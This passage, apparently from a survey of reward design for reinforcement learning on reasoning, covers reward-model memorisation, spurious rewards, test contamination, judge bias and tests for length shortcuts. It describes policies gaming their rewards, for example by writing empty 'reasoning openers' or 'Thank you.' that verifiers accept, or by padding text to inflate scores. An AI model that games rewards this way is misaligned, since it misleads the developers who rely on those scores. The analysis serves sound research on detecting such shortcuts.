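The probability reward is more tolerant of wording than BLEU or ROUGE-L because it doesn't depend on how the reasoning is phrased. The correct apples solution would get a high reward if it made "2 dollars" likely, however little it resembled the reference. But the wording of the final answer can still matter. If the reference is "about 6:1" and the policy's reasoning points towards "six to one", the reference answer may get a low probability even though both are correct.

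Averaging also brings back a weakness of overlap, which is that a response can score well despite missing the decisive token. In a five-token answer with one decisive token, a policy that is certain of the other four and gives the decisive one a probability of 0.01 still gets a reward of 0.80. If the probabilities of the other four don't vary across a group, the decisive token determines the ranking and GRPO restores its influence. In longer answers, small variations in the probabilities of ordinary words can outweigh it.

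The policy's own final answer has no effect on the reward, because the program replaces it with the reference answer. A policy could reach "2 dollars" in its reasoning, write "3 dollars" by mistake, and still receive a high reward for the whole response, including the mistake. This should be rare, since a final answer normally follows from the reasoning before it, and the benchmark results suggest that it does little harm.

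The more serious limit of the probability reward is that a lucky guess can earn as much as a valid derivation, which is also true of a check on the final answer. If a policy writes a plausible answer early and then a justification for it, the reference answer becomes very probable whenever the guess was right. Yu and colleagues say the probability reward has an advantage over 0-or-1 rewards because an answer of 199 is generally better than 1 when the reference is 200. This may be true for a measurement, but in a counting problem 199 can come from a method that is wrong from the start. Token probabilities also don't measure numerical distance.

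### Matching only selected parts of the reference

Another remedy is to apply literal matching only to the key content of a reference answer. RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards, 2026) extracts this content and rewards partial matches with it, so the policy can phrase the rest differently.

Whether this helps with reasoning depends on which content is selected. If the key content of the apples reference is only "2 dollars", the right answer gets full credit and the copy ending in "3 dollars" gets none. If the key content is "apples", "cost", "6" and "2", the wrong copy matches three of the four items and the right answer matches only two. Correct intermediate results would be the natural choice for mathematics, but a different valid method may never produce them.

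Partial matching also lets a policy earn reward for mentioning the right items without connecting them. Giving the overlap reward only when the final answer is correct would at least withhold it from copied text that ends in a wrong answer, just as multiplication withholds the concision rewards from wrong answers. But this requires a reliable way to check the answer, and overlap rewards are most attractive where no such check exists.

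## Rewards for memorised patterns instead of sound reasoning

An overlap reward compares answers with a stored text. Memorisation can have a similar effect without one, because a model's weights retain traces of its training data. A reward model may rank two answers correctly only because it saw that pair and its label during training, so it looks more reliable than it is on new answers. A policy may also solve a problem only because it has seen the problem before. A check of the final answer rewards this as much as working the answer out, so training looks more effective than it was, even when the reward is sound.

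### What reward models memorise

Reward models usually do better on pairs they trained on than on new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the difference for each pair. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is

$$\mathrm{CM}=\mathbb{E}\big[p\mid\text{pair in the training data}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p\mid\text{pair left out}\big],$$

where $p=\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded preference. Suppose $p$ averages 0.90 for models that trained on a pair and 0.35 for models that didn't. The difference is 0.55, so the correct ranking depends on having seen the pair. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the models may rank the pair well in both cases or badly in both. The researchers therefore analysed the two averages separately as well.

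To estimate the averages, the researchers trained 25 reward models per dataset on different subsets, with each pair included in 20 of them. They kept each user's pairs together, so a model trained without a pair couldn't learn that user's tastes from their other pairs. One dataset, PRISM, has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, and 21 language models wrote the opening answers in its conversations. The other, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and a single language model wrote all the answers. The researchers then measured how the two answers in each pair differed on 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and added information about the users and the answering models. They trained a small network to predict memorisation from these data and used it to identify which features mattered most.

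How clearly the user preferred one answer was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation in both datasets. On PRISM, the clearer the preference, the higher $p$ was after training on the pair, while $p$ on left-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, arguing that an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the subtle ones. However, the training objective for PRISM already used the strength of each preference, which may partly explain the wider score gaps. The reward models for COMMUNITY had no direct access to preference strength, yet it still predicted memorisation, so the objective can't be the whole explanation.

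The reward models also memorised traits of the datasets. In PRISM, they learned to recognise the styles of particular answering models and favour some of them. When a usually disfavoured model had written the preferred answer, the reward models did much worse if they hadn't trained on that pair. In COMMUNITY, the user's education was an important trait. The reward models did notably poorly on pairs left out of training when the user had at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment.

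A preference for certain answering models correlates with what people in PRISM preferred, but it fails when a good model makes a mistake. It is also of little use in reinforcement learning, where all the answers come from the same policy. Reasoning data could contain a similar cue if most correct solutions came from one model and most wrong ones from another.

Length follows the opposite pattern. It influenced the scores of pairs left out of training more than those of trained pairs, so the reward models applied the preference for longer answers too broadly and memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, the preferred answer in the most strongly memorised pairs was typically brief, sometimes a single word. The models also tended to favour compliance, so they had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

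The Bradley-Terry loss may explain why this happens. A pair's influence on training is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the preferred answer. If the model has learned to give the longer answer a 70% chance, pairs in which the longer answer won have a weight of 0.3, and the exceptions, in which the shorter one won, have a weight of 0.7. If the model can't learn a general rule for the exceptions, it can still lower the loss by memorising them individually.

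High accuracy on training pairs can hide a length bias. The reward model ranks the shorter preferred answers correctly because it has memorised them, but it relies on length when it scores new text. Nearly all of a policy's answers during reinforcement learning are new text.

The study has several limits. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, which is tiny by current standards. The 3-billion-parameter version gave closely matching results on PRISM, but it is still small. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although validation accuracy peaked after one, so a well-tuned reward model would probably memorise less. The scores are noisy because only five models were used to estimate performance on each left-out pair, and the features explained just 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these links are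 associations, not causes. Both datasets contain ordinary conversations, so evidence on reward models for mathematics has to come from other studies.

### Scoring a solution without its question

Whether a solution is correct depends on the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models for mathematics use the problem statement. They tested process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, and both an outcome and a process reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, by changing the input and measuring how much the score changed.

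In the detailed tests with the smallest Skywork model, deleting the question changed the scores least. Pairing a solution with another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Deleting half of the solution's steps also changed the scores substantially. The paper shows these changes only in density plots, but it reports numbers for best-of-$n$ selection. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Llama reward models chose among eight by a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy.

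| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model (1.5B) | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution without its second half | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with another question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question caused a drop of 0.4 points for the Skywork model, about a fifth of the 2.1 points that the reward model had added. It removed 29% of the benefit for the Llama outcome model and 23% for the Llama process model. The question therefore contributes something, but most of the benefit remains without it.

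The results only partly support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models score whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem. A model that ignored the question would give a solution the same score whichever question it received, but with the wrong question the two Llama models chose worse solutions than the policy produced without selection. The large score changes after numbers in the question were altered may even be correct. If the baker in the earlier example buys nine boxes of eggs instead of seven, a solution that begins with seven boxes is wrong and should lose points. The plots show how much the scores changed but not whether they rose or fell, so they can't settle whether the changes were correct.

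Deleting the question would do little harm even to a reward model that checks the reasoning, because solutions usually repeat the important numbers and many mistakes are calculation errors that a reader can find without the problem statement. "Seven times 12 is 74" is wrong whatever the question was. Without the question, however, the model would miss the error in a solution that misreads the problem and then calculates correctly. The experiment also doesn't compare familiar problems with new ones, so it can't show whether the reward models recognise memorised solution patterns or follow the arithmetic.

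### Formulaic text that verifiers accept

Some verifiers are general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. They tolerate differences in wording that a rule-based checker cannot, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that they can also accept a response that is only a symbol or a "reasoning opener", a stock phrase that announces a solution without providing one. The openers usually caused more serious errors than the symbols. This is probably because such phrases mostly came before real solutions in the verifier's training data, so the verifier learned to treat the phrases themselves as a sign of quality.

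Even rare errors of this kind can do a lot of damage in GRPO. Suppose a policy fails a hard problem in seven of eight attempts, and the eighth is an empty opener that the verifier accepts. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct solution would. Unlike a correct solution, the opener can be reused on every other problem. The policy that Cheng and colleagues trained against a process reward model similarly ended up writing "Thank you." instead of solutions.

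Whether a policy finds such a flaw depends partly on what it already tends to write. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a policy too weak to produce the triggering text can't exploit the flaw. In one experiment it covers, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after the researchers primed it, but Qwen models of similar size did not.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* uses data augmentation, adding constructed examples to the verifier's training data, which significantly reduced the false acceptances. However, training against known tricks does not guarantee that the verifier will resist new ones.

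### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Rule-based checks of the final answer don't have this weakness, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised doubts about how much of their success is due to the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correctness reward with progressively worse ones. One rewarded responses that matched the model's own most frequent answer to each problem. Another did the same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong. A third rewarded any answer in the required box, and a fourth gave each response 1 or 0 at random. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

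| What the reward favoured | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's most frequent answer | 27.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The wrong-answer reward may still teach useful habits, because it favours complete responses with a plausible answer in the right format. The random reward provides no such information. Its advantages are unrelated to the text and average zero, so they should make every kind of answer more likely as often as they make it less likely.

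The clipping in GRPO breaks this balance. The algorithm reuses each batch of answers for several updates and tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling. Once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative one still lowers the token's probability. Below $1-\epsilon$, only a positive advantage has an effect, and it raises the probability. Under random rewards, clipping therefore moves probabilities that have drifted too far in either direction back toward their values at sampling.

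Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* how clipping favours tokens that were already likely. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with an initial probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down but does push it back up after a fall. A token with an initial probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can push it in either direction. Over many updates, the policy becomes more likely to do what it already usually did.

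Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and called it code reasoning. The model writes Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Prompts that encouraged code also raised accuracy, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation.

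However, more frequent code reasoning can't explain the whole gain. With 65% of answers containing code, these two accuracies give an average of 49.4%, which matches the starting score. If every answer contained code and the accuracies stayed the same, the average would be 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The random reward produced a gain of 21.4 points, so answers with code, answers without it, or both must also have become more accurate.

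### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, versus 2.4% for Llama. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and answered it correctly.

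Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete truncated problems from newer benchmarks. It completed none of those in a version of LiveMathBench released after the models, and answered only 2%. It completed 20% of those from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. This is strong evidence that the older benchmarks had leaked into the training data.

Leaked problems alone don't prove that random rewards work by triggering recall, so Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a clean dataset of randomly generated arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. The correct reward, based on how close the answer was to the true value, steadily improved performance beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and practically none on ten-step ones. Rewarding the opposite of correctness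 made performance collapse.

The researchers conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in that its answers are long decimals, so success depends on exact arithmetic and a better choice of method helps little. The clipping argument also predicts the result without contamination. The researchers say that the typical token probability on ten-step problems is about 0.5, where clipping has no clear bias, but the digits in a long calculation may be hard to predict simply because the calculation is hard.

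Two years of the same competition give a closer comparison. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points from the random reward and 15.3 from the correct one. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. These results fit the contamination account, though each year's set has only 30 problems and the 2025 set may be harder for reasons other than being new.

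Part of the gain may come from underestimating the model's accuracy before training, rather than from recall or reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question is wrapped in a chat template, the standard set of markers around a prompt. Without the template, the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had significantly understated the model's accuracy before training. Better prompts and settings would have produced some of the reported gains without training.

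### Later evidence on random rewards

The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping bias as the explanation, which the first version had left open. Shao and colleagues also state that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect real improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that clipping makes a policy's output more predictable, but finds that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. It proposes an explanation for how spurious rewards could help on uncontaminated data.

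Results from other model families also suggest that contamination isn't the only cause. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards improved a Llama model on two types of logic task but not on the others tested. The model rarely wrote code before or after training, so code reasoning can't explain the improvement either.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further by removing the problems from training. The researchers gave an intermediate version of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and rewarded its responses at random. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a very different outcome. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

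Neither the rewards nor the problems in this experiment contained any mathematics to learn from, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. That could be a way of reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that much of the increase might come from the model learning to follow the instruction to put its final answer on a separate line in a set format.

*Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, treats the question as open. It lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the base model as competing explanations, and cites a finding that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and several of these causes could act together.

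### What random rewards imply for other rewards

A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't favour memorised answers over sound reasoning. The gains it produces are therefore evidence about the base model, the training algorithm and the benchmark. They don't show that correctness rewards are useless, since those rewards did clearly better than spurious ones on RandomCalculation and AIME 2025.

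The results affect how strongly a benchmark gain supports any other reward. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about ten points. Since random rewards can raise the same model's MATH-500 score by 21 points, that increase alone is weak evidence that the process reward measured anything useful. Their comparison with summed rewards is more informative because summed rewards lowered the accuracy of the same base model. RLPR, which rewards the probability of the reference answer, has firmer support because it also outperformed a rule-based check on Llama and Gemma models.

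A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. If a new reward raises accuracy by 20 points and a random one raises it by 18 under the same conditions, at most two points of the gain can be attributed to the new reward. Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families, and Wu and colleagues add that the test problems should be uncontaminated.

### Right answers that don't depend on the reasoning

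Even with a correct reward and new problems, a policy can learn to answer without using the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 types of automatically generated puzzle. They cut off the reasoning after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full chain:

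$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T).$$

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. $T$ is the number of tokens in the chain, $p_k$ is the probability of the answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. CIR is close to zero if the model was already certain of its answer before reasoning.

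The researchers also removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the puzzle from what remained, with and without the question. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with a correctness reward improved its accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the written reasoning contributed little.

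The puzzles are generated by a program, so the policy may have learned a general method that it carries out internally, rather than memorising. The method could even be sound, but the reward doesn't encourage the policy to write it down, so a reader who checks the text would not be checking the method the policy used.

Fine-tuning on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised both scores. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them and kept accuracy about the same, but the measures then become proxies that a policy could exploit. CIR averages over every token, so a 100-token chain that reaches the decisive step after 90 tokens scores far higher than one that reaches it after 10 and uses the rest to check the result. A policy rewarded for CIR could therefore increase its reward by adding padding before the decisive step.

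## Testing a reward signal for shortcuts before policy training

Tests that take less work than training a policy can reveal whether a reward favours padding, because a reward model will score any text, including text written to exploit its flaws. The table lists six such tests, roughly in order of how much work they take.

| Test | What it requires | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
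| Length-only baseline | Labelled pairs and a word count | How much accuracy length alone would give | Whether the reward model uses length |
| Correlation within a prompt | Several answers to each prompt | Whether longer answers to the same question score higher | Whether they are better answers |
| Accuracy split by length | Labelled pairs | Whether errors are more common when the right answer is shorter | Whether those pairs are simply harder |
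| Counterfactual pairs | Rewritten answers that people have checked | The effect of one chosen feature | Features nobody thought to vary |
| Best-of-$n$ with growing $n$ | Many answers to problems with known solutions | Whether selection adds accuracy or only length | Text the current policy never writes |
| Independent judge | One or more stronger models | Gains in reward that the judge rejects | Errors the judge shares |

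### Word counts and correlations

A length-only baseline always picks the longer answer. If it is right in 60% of the test pairs, a reward model with 62% accuracy may have learned little beyond preferring longer answers. Another useful check is how often the reward model picks the longer answer. If the longer answer is right in half of the pairs and the reward model picks it in 70%, the model relies too much on length or on something correlated with it.

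Correlating length with score within each prompt's answers needs no labels, but the result is easy to misread. With 64 answers per prompt, chance alone produces an average absolute correlation of about 0.10, so the average should use signed correlations. The slope of score against length measures how much padding raises the score, which the correlation doesn't. If 100 extra tokens add 0.2 points and correct answers score 0.5 points higher than wrong ones on average, 250 tokens of padding can cancel the advantage of being right. For problems with known answers, the slope among correct answers alone is the most informative, because correctness can't explain it, although useful detail still can.

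### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer first in 95% of pairs where the correct answer is longer and 55% of pairs where it is shorter. If the test set has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the model's overall accuracy is 75%. A model that scores 75% on each kind would have the same overall accuracy, so the average doesn't show the first model's 40-point gap.

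Average accuracy also depends on how often the correct answer is the longer one. The first reward model scores 87% if the correct answer is longer in 80% of the test pairs, but 63% if it is longer in only 20%. A policy can change this proportion during training by learning to write longer wrong answers. A wrong answer beats the correct one in 45% of pairs when it is longer, compared with 5% when it is shorter.

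Converting the two accuracies to log-odds, 2.94 and 0.20, gives a rough estimate of how much correctness and length each affect the scores. If their effects are additive, being correct adds 1.57 points and being longer adds 1.37, so length counts almost as much as correctness.

The gap does not prove length bias, because the two groups contain different problems, and the pairs with a short correct answer might be harder to judge for other reasons. To rule this out, a test has to change the length of an answer while keeping the problem and the reasoning the same.

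### Building counterfactual pairs

A language model can write the longer version, but rewriting also changes other things, such as grammar and tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to produce a new base version. The test compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so changes that GPT-4o makes in any rewrite should appear in both.

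The researchers did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature they used 100 questions and collected three human judgements per pair, taking the majority verdict as the human preference. They then computed two figures for each reward model. Skew is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its preference differs from the human one:

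$$\mathrm{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i |m_i-h_i|.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the altered version of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is defined the same way for the human verdict.

A reward model's skew toward a feature can differ sharply from its miscalibration, the rate at which it disagrees with people. Four reward models trained on a Skywork dataset preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs and longer answers in only 60.1%. But people liked the lists too, so miscalibration for lists was only about 15%, the lowest of the five features. For jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%, so a coin toss would have matched human judgments at least as well. Across all features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. Equal skews don't guarantee agreement either, since a reward model and a group of people can each prefer the longer version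 half of the time and still disagree on every pair.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature's strength and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The preference for these features was much weaker in the training data than in the reward model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

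The human votes show which version people prefer, but not whether only one feature changed. One of the paper's length examples expands a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise to 41 words. The longer version recommends 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and replaces "stress" with a phrase about cortisol levels, so it adds content and jargon as well as length. With 100 pairs per feature, there is also a sampling error of about five percentage points.

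Validation can be stricter for reasoning tasks. A program can confirm that the original solution and its longer rewrite reach the same final answer, and a person can check that the rewrite hasn't fixed a mistake or added a missing step. A version padded with a repeated sentence can serve as a control. If the score rises for the fluent rewrite but not for the padded version, the reward model is probably responding to explanation or style rather than length itself.

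Pairs used for training can no longer serve as an independent test. Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on examples in which the version with the unwanted feature was always rejected. Average miscalibration across the five features fell to 32.5%, but it fell by only 3.4 points for length, and the average alone would have hidden increases for lists and excessive agreement.

### Pairs that separate wording from correctness

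Testing for an overlap shortcut requires a different kind of pair, with a correct solution in new words and a near-copy of the reference with one wrong value. Adding the two easy cases, a correct copy and a wrong paraphrase, shows how much of the score comes from wording and how much from correctness. For the baker's problem, the reference solution is "Seven boxes hold 84 eggs; 84 minus 59 is 25" and the paraphrase is "12 times 7 makes 84 and taking away 59 leaves 25". The wrong versions end in 35. The table gives the ROUGE-L F1 scores.

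| Wording | Result 25 (right) | Result 35 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the reference | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrased | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Copying the wording adds 0.71 to the score, while getting the answer right adds 0.10. A sound reward would score both correct versions nearly the same and both wrong ones clearly lower.

The near-copy and the paraphrase should be about equally long, so that the test doesn't measure length again. Another version has a wrong intermediate value but the right final answer. A signal that gives it full marks is checking only the result. Reward models that aren't given the reference solution need this test on both familiar and new problems, because they may have memorised the wording during training. It is also easy to delete the question and see how much of the score depends on the solution text alone.

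A small edit that makes a response wrong can barely change its learned score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A correct explanation that mentioned quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

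### What the public benchmarks control for

RM-Bench applies the same idea to style. It contains about 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o wrote several answers to each problem, and a program picked a right one and a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, a reward model can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting from the answers to make detailed plain-text versions, and summarised those to make short ones.

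Comparing each of three styles of correct answer with each of three styles of incorrect answer gives nine accuracies per problem set. Easy accuracy averages the three cases in which the correct answer has the richer style. Normal accuracy averages the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy averages the three in which the incorrect answer has the richer style. A rule that always picked the longer answer would score close to 100% on the easy cases, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

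| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork and Nemotron have almost the same average accuracy, but the gap between easy and hard accuracy is 42 points for Skywork and 25 for Nemotron. Skywork's hard accuracy in mathematics was only 28.4%. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the correct answer is plainer, so testing only for a preference for length would miss it.

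The nine individual accuracies can separate the effects of length and formatting. Comparing short answers with detailed plain-text answers varies length and detail, while comparing plain text with Markdown mainly varies formatting. In mathematics, length is closely controlled, since correct and incorrect answers in the same style differ by at most four tokens on average. In chat, the detailed incorrect answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so even normal accuracy includes some effect of length.

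*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to test general quality. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% are previously unreleased prompts from real users, which makes memorisation less likely. In most domains the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that won 92% of single comparisons would beat all three wrong answers only 78% of the time.

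The benchmark's questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, test whether a reward scores those answers similarly. Every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. None of the benchmark's domains isolates length, but a developer could apply the same rule to short and long versions of one correct solution.

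In the published RewardBench 2 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1 overall and scores 77.6 in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores 79.5 overall but 89.8 in mathematics. A reward model can score well overall and still have a strong style bias. The Gemma-based reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for *Patterning in Practice* scored 77.4 on RewardBench 2 but did worse than guessing on RM-Bench's hard cases. The paper describes the curated Skywork-V2 series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench.

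*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers that compare an answer with a reference answer. Its 1,000 questions each have one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every label. The questions divide equally into those answered with a number, an algebraic expression, a multiple-choice option or short text. A harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two.

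| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.0% | 65.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (specialised) | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

The rule-based checker scored 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on short text, where guessing would get 50%. Averages can also mislead on the hard set, where 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, almost as much as GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-30B-A3B's low score on this set is partly a result of how the set was made, because it was one of the five models used to select the hard cases. VerifyBench balances right and wrong responses but doesn't pair correct paraphrases with near-copies, so a test for overlap would need to add those pairs.

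Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of policy training only loosely. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance on several tasks, but they tested only four reward models and the result was not statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies after training.

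### Increasing the pressure with best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling exposes flaws that rarely show up in ordinary pairs. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are short and correct, 35% short and wrong, and 5% long and wrong. A reward model ranks the short answers properly but puts the long wrong ones first. It still ranks the correct answer higher in 87.5% of randomly chosen correct-wrong pairs. Best-of-$n$ picks a correct answer only if the sample contains at least one and no long wrong answer, which has probability $0.95^n-0.35^n$. With 100 tokens in a short answer and 400 in a long one, the results are:

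| $n$ | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 115 |
| 4 | 80% | 156 |
| 16 | 44% | 268 |
| 64 | 4% | 389 |

A developer who stopped testing at $n=4$ would accept this reward model. The flaw isn't visible in the reward, which rises throughout. Greater length can suggest a flaw but doesn't prove one, because harder problems may need longer solutions. The test therefore also needs known answers to check correctness. A developer can sample a few hundred answers per problem once and calculate the results for every smaller $n$ from the same scores. Grouping the selected answers by length also lets the developer estimate, without training a policy, how much of the reward gain is not due to length.

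Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.87 between the average results and RewardBench 2 scores. The scores were much less closely related to results after PPO training. Of the 17 reward models they used to train policies, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, particularly when they came from a different base model than the policy.

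This suggests that best-of-$n$ can rule out a bad reward but can't show that a reward is safe to train on. Best-of-$n$ selects only from answers the current policy writes, but reinforcement learning can move the policy well beyond them.

### Correcting the judge for length

Without known answers, someone has to judge the selected text, and a judge that favours long answers can hide the same bias in the reward. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much answer length can affect a judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, which by definition has a 50% win rate against itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

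Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}+\psi\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The difficulty of instruction $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted coefficients. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a very large difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero removes the length term, and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

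For example, with $\theta=-0.4$, $\phi=1$ and difficulty ignored, the model would win 40% of comparisons at equal length. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.76 and the model wins 59%, so the judge's preference for long answers makes the model appear better than the baseline when it is worse.

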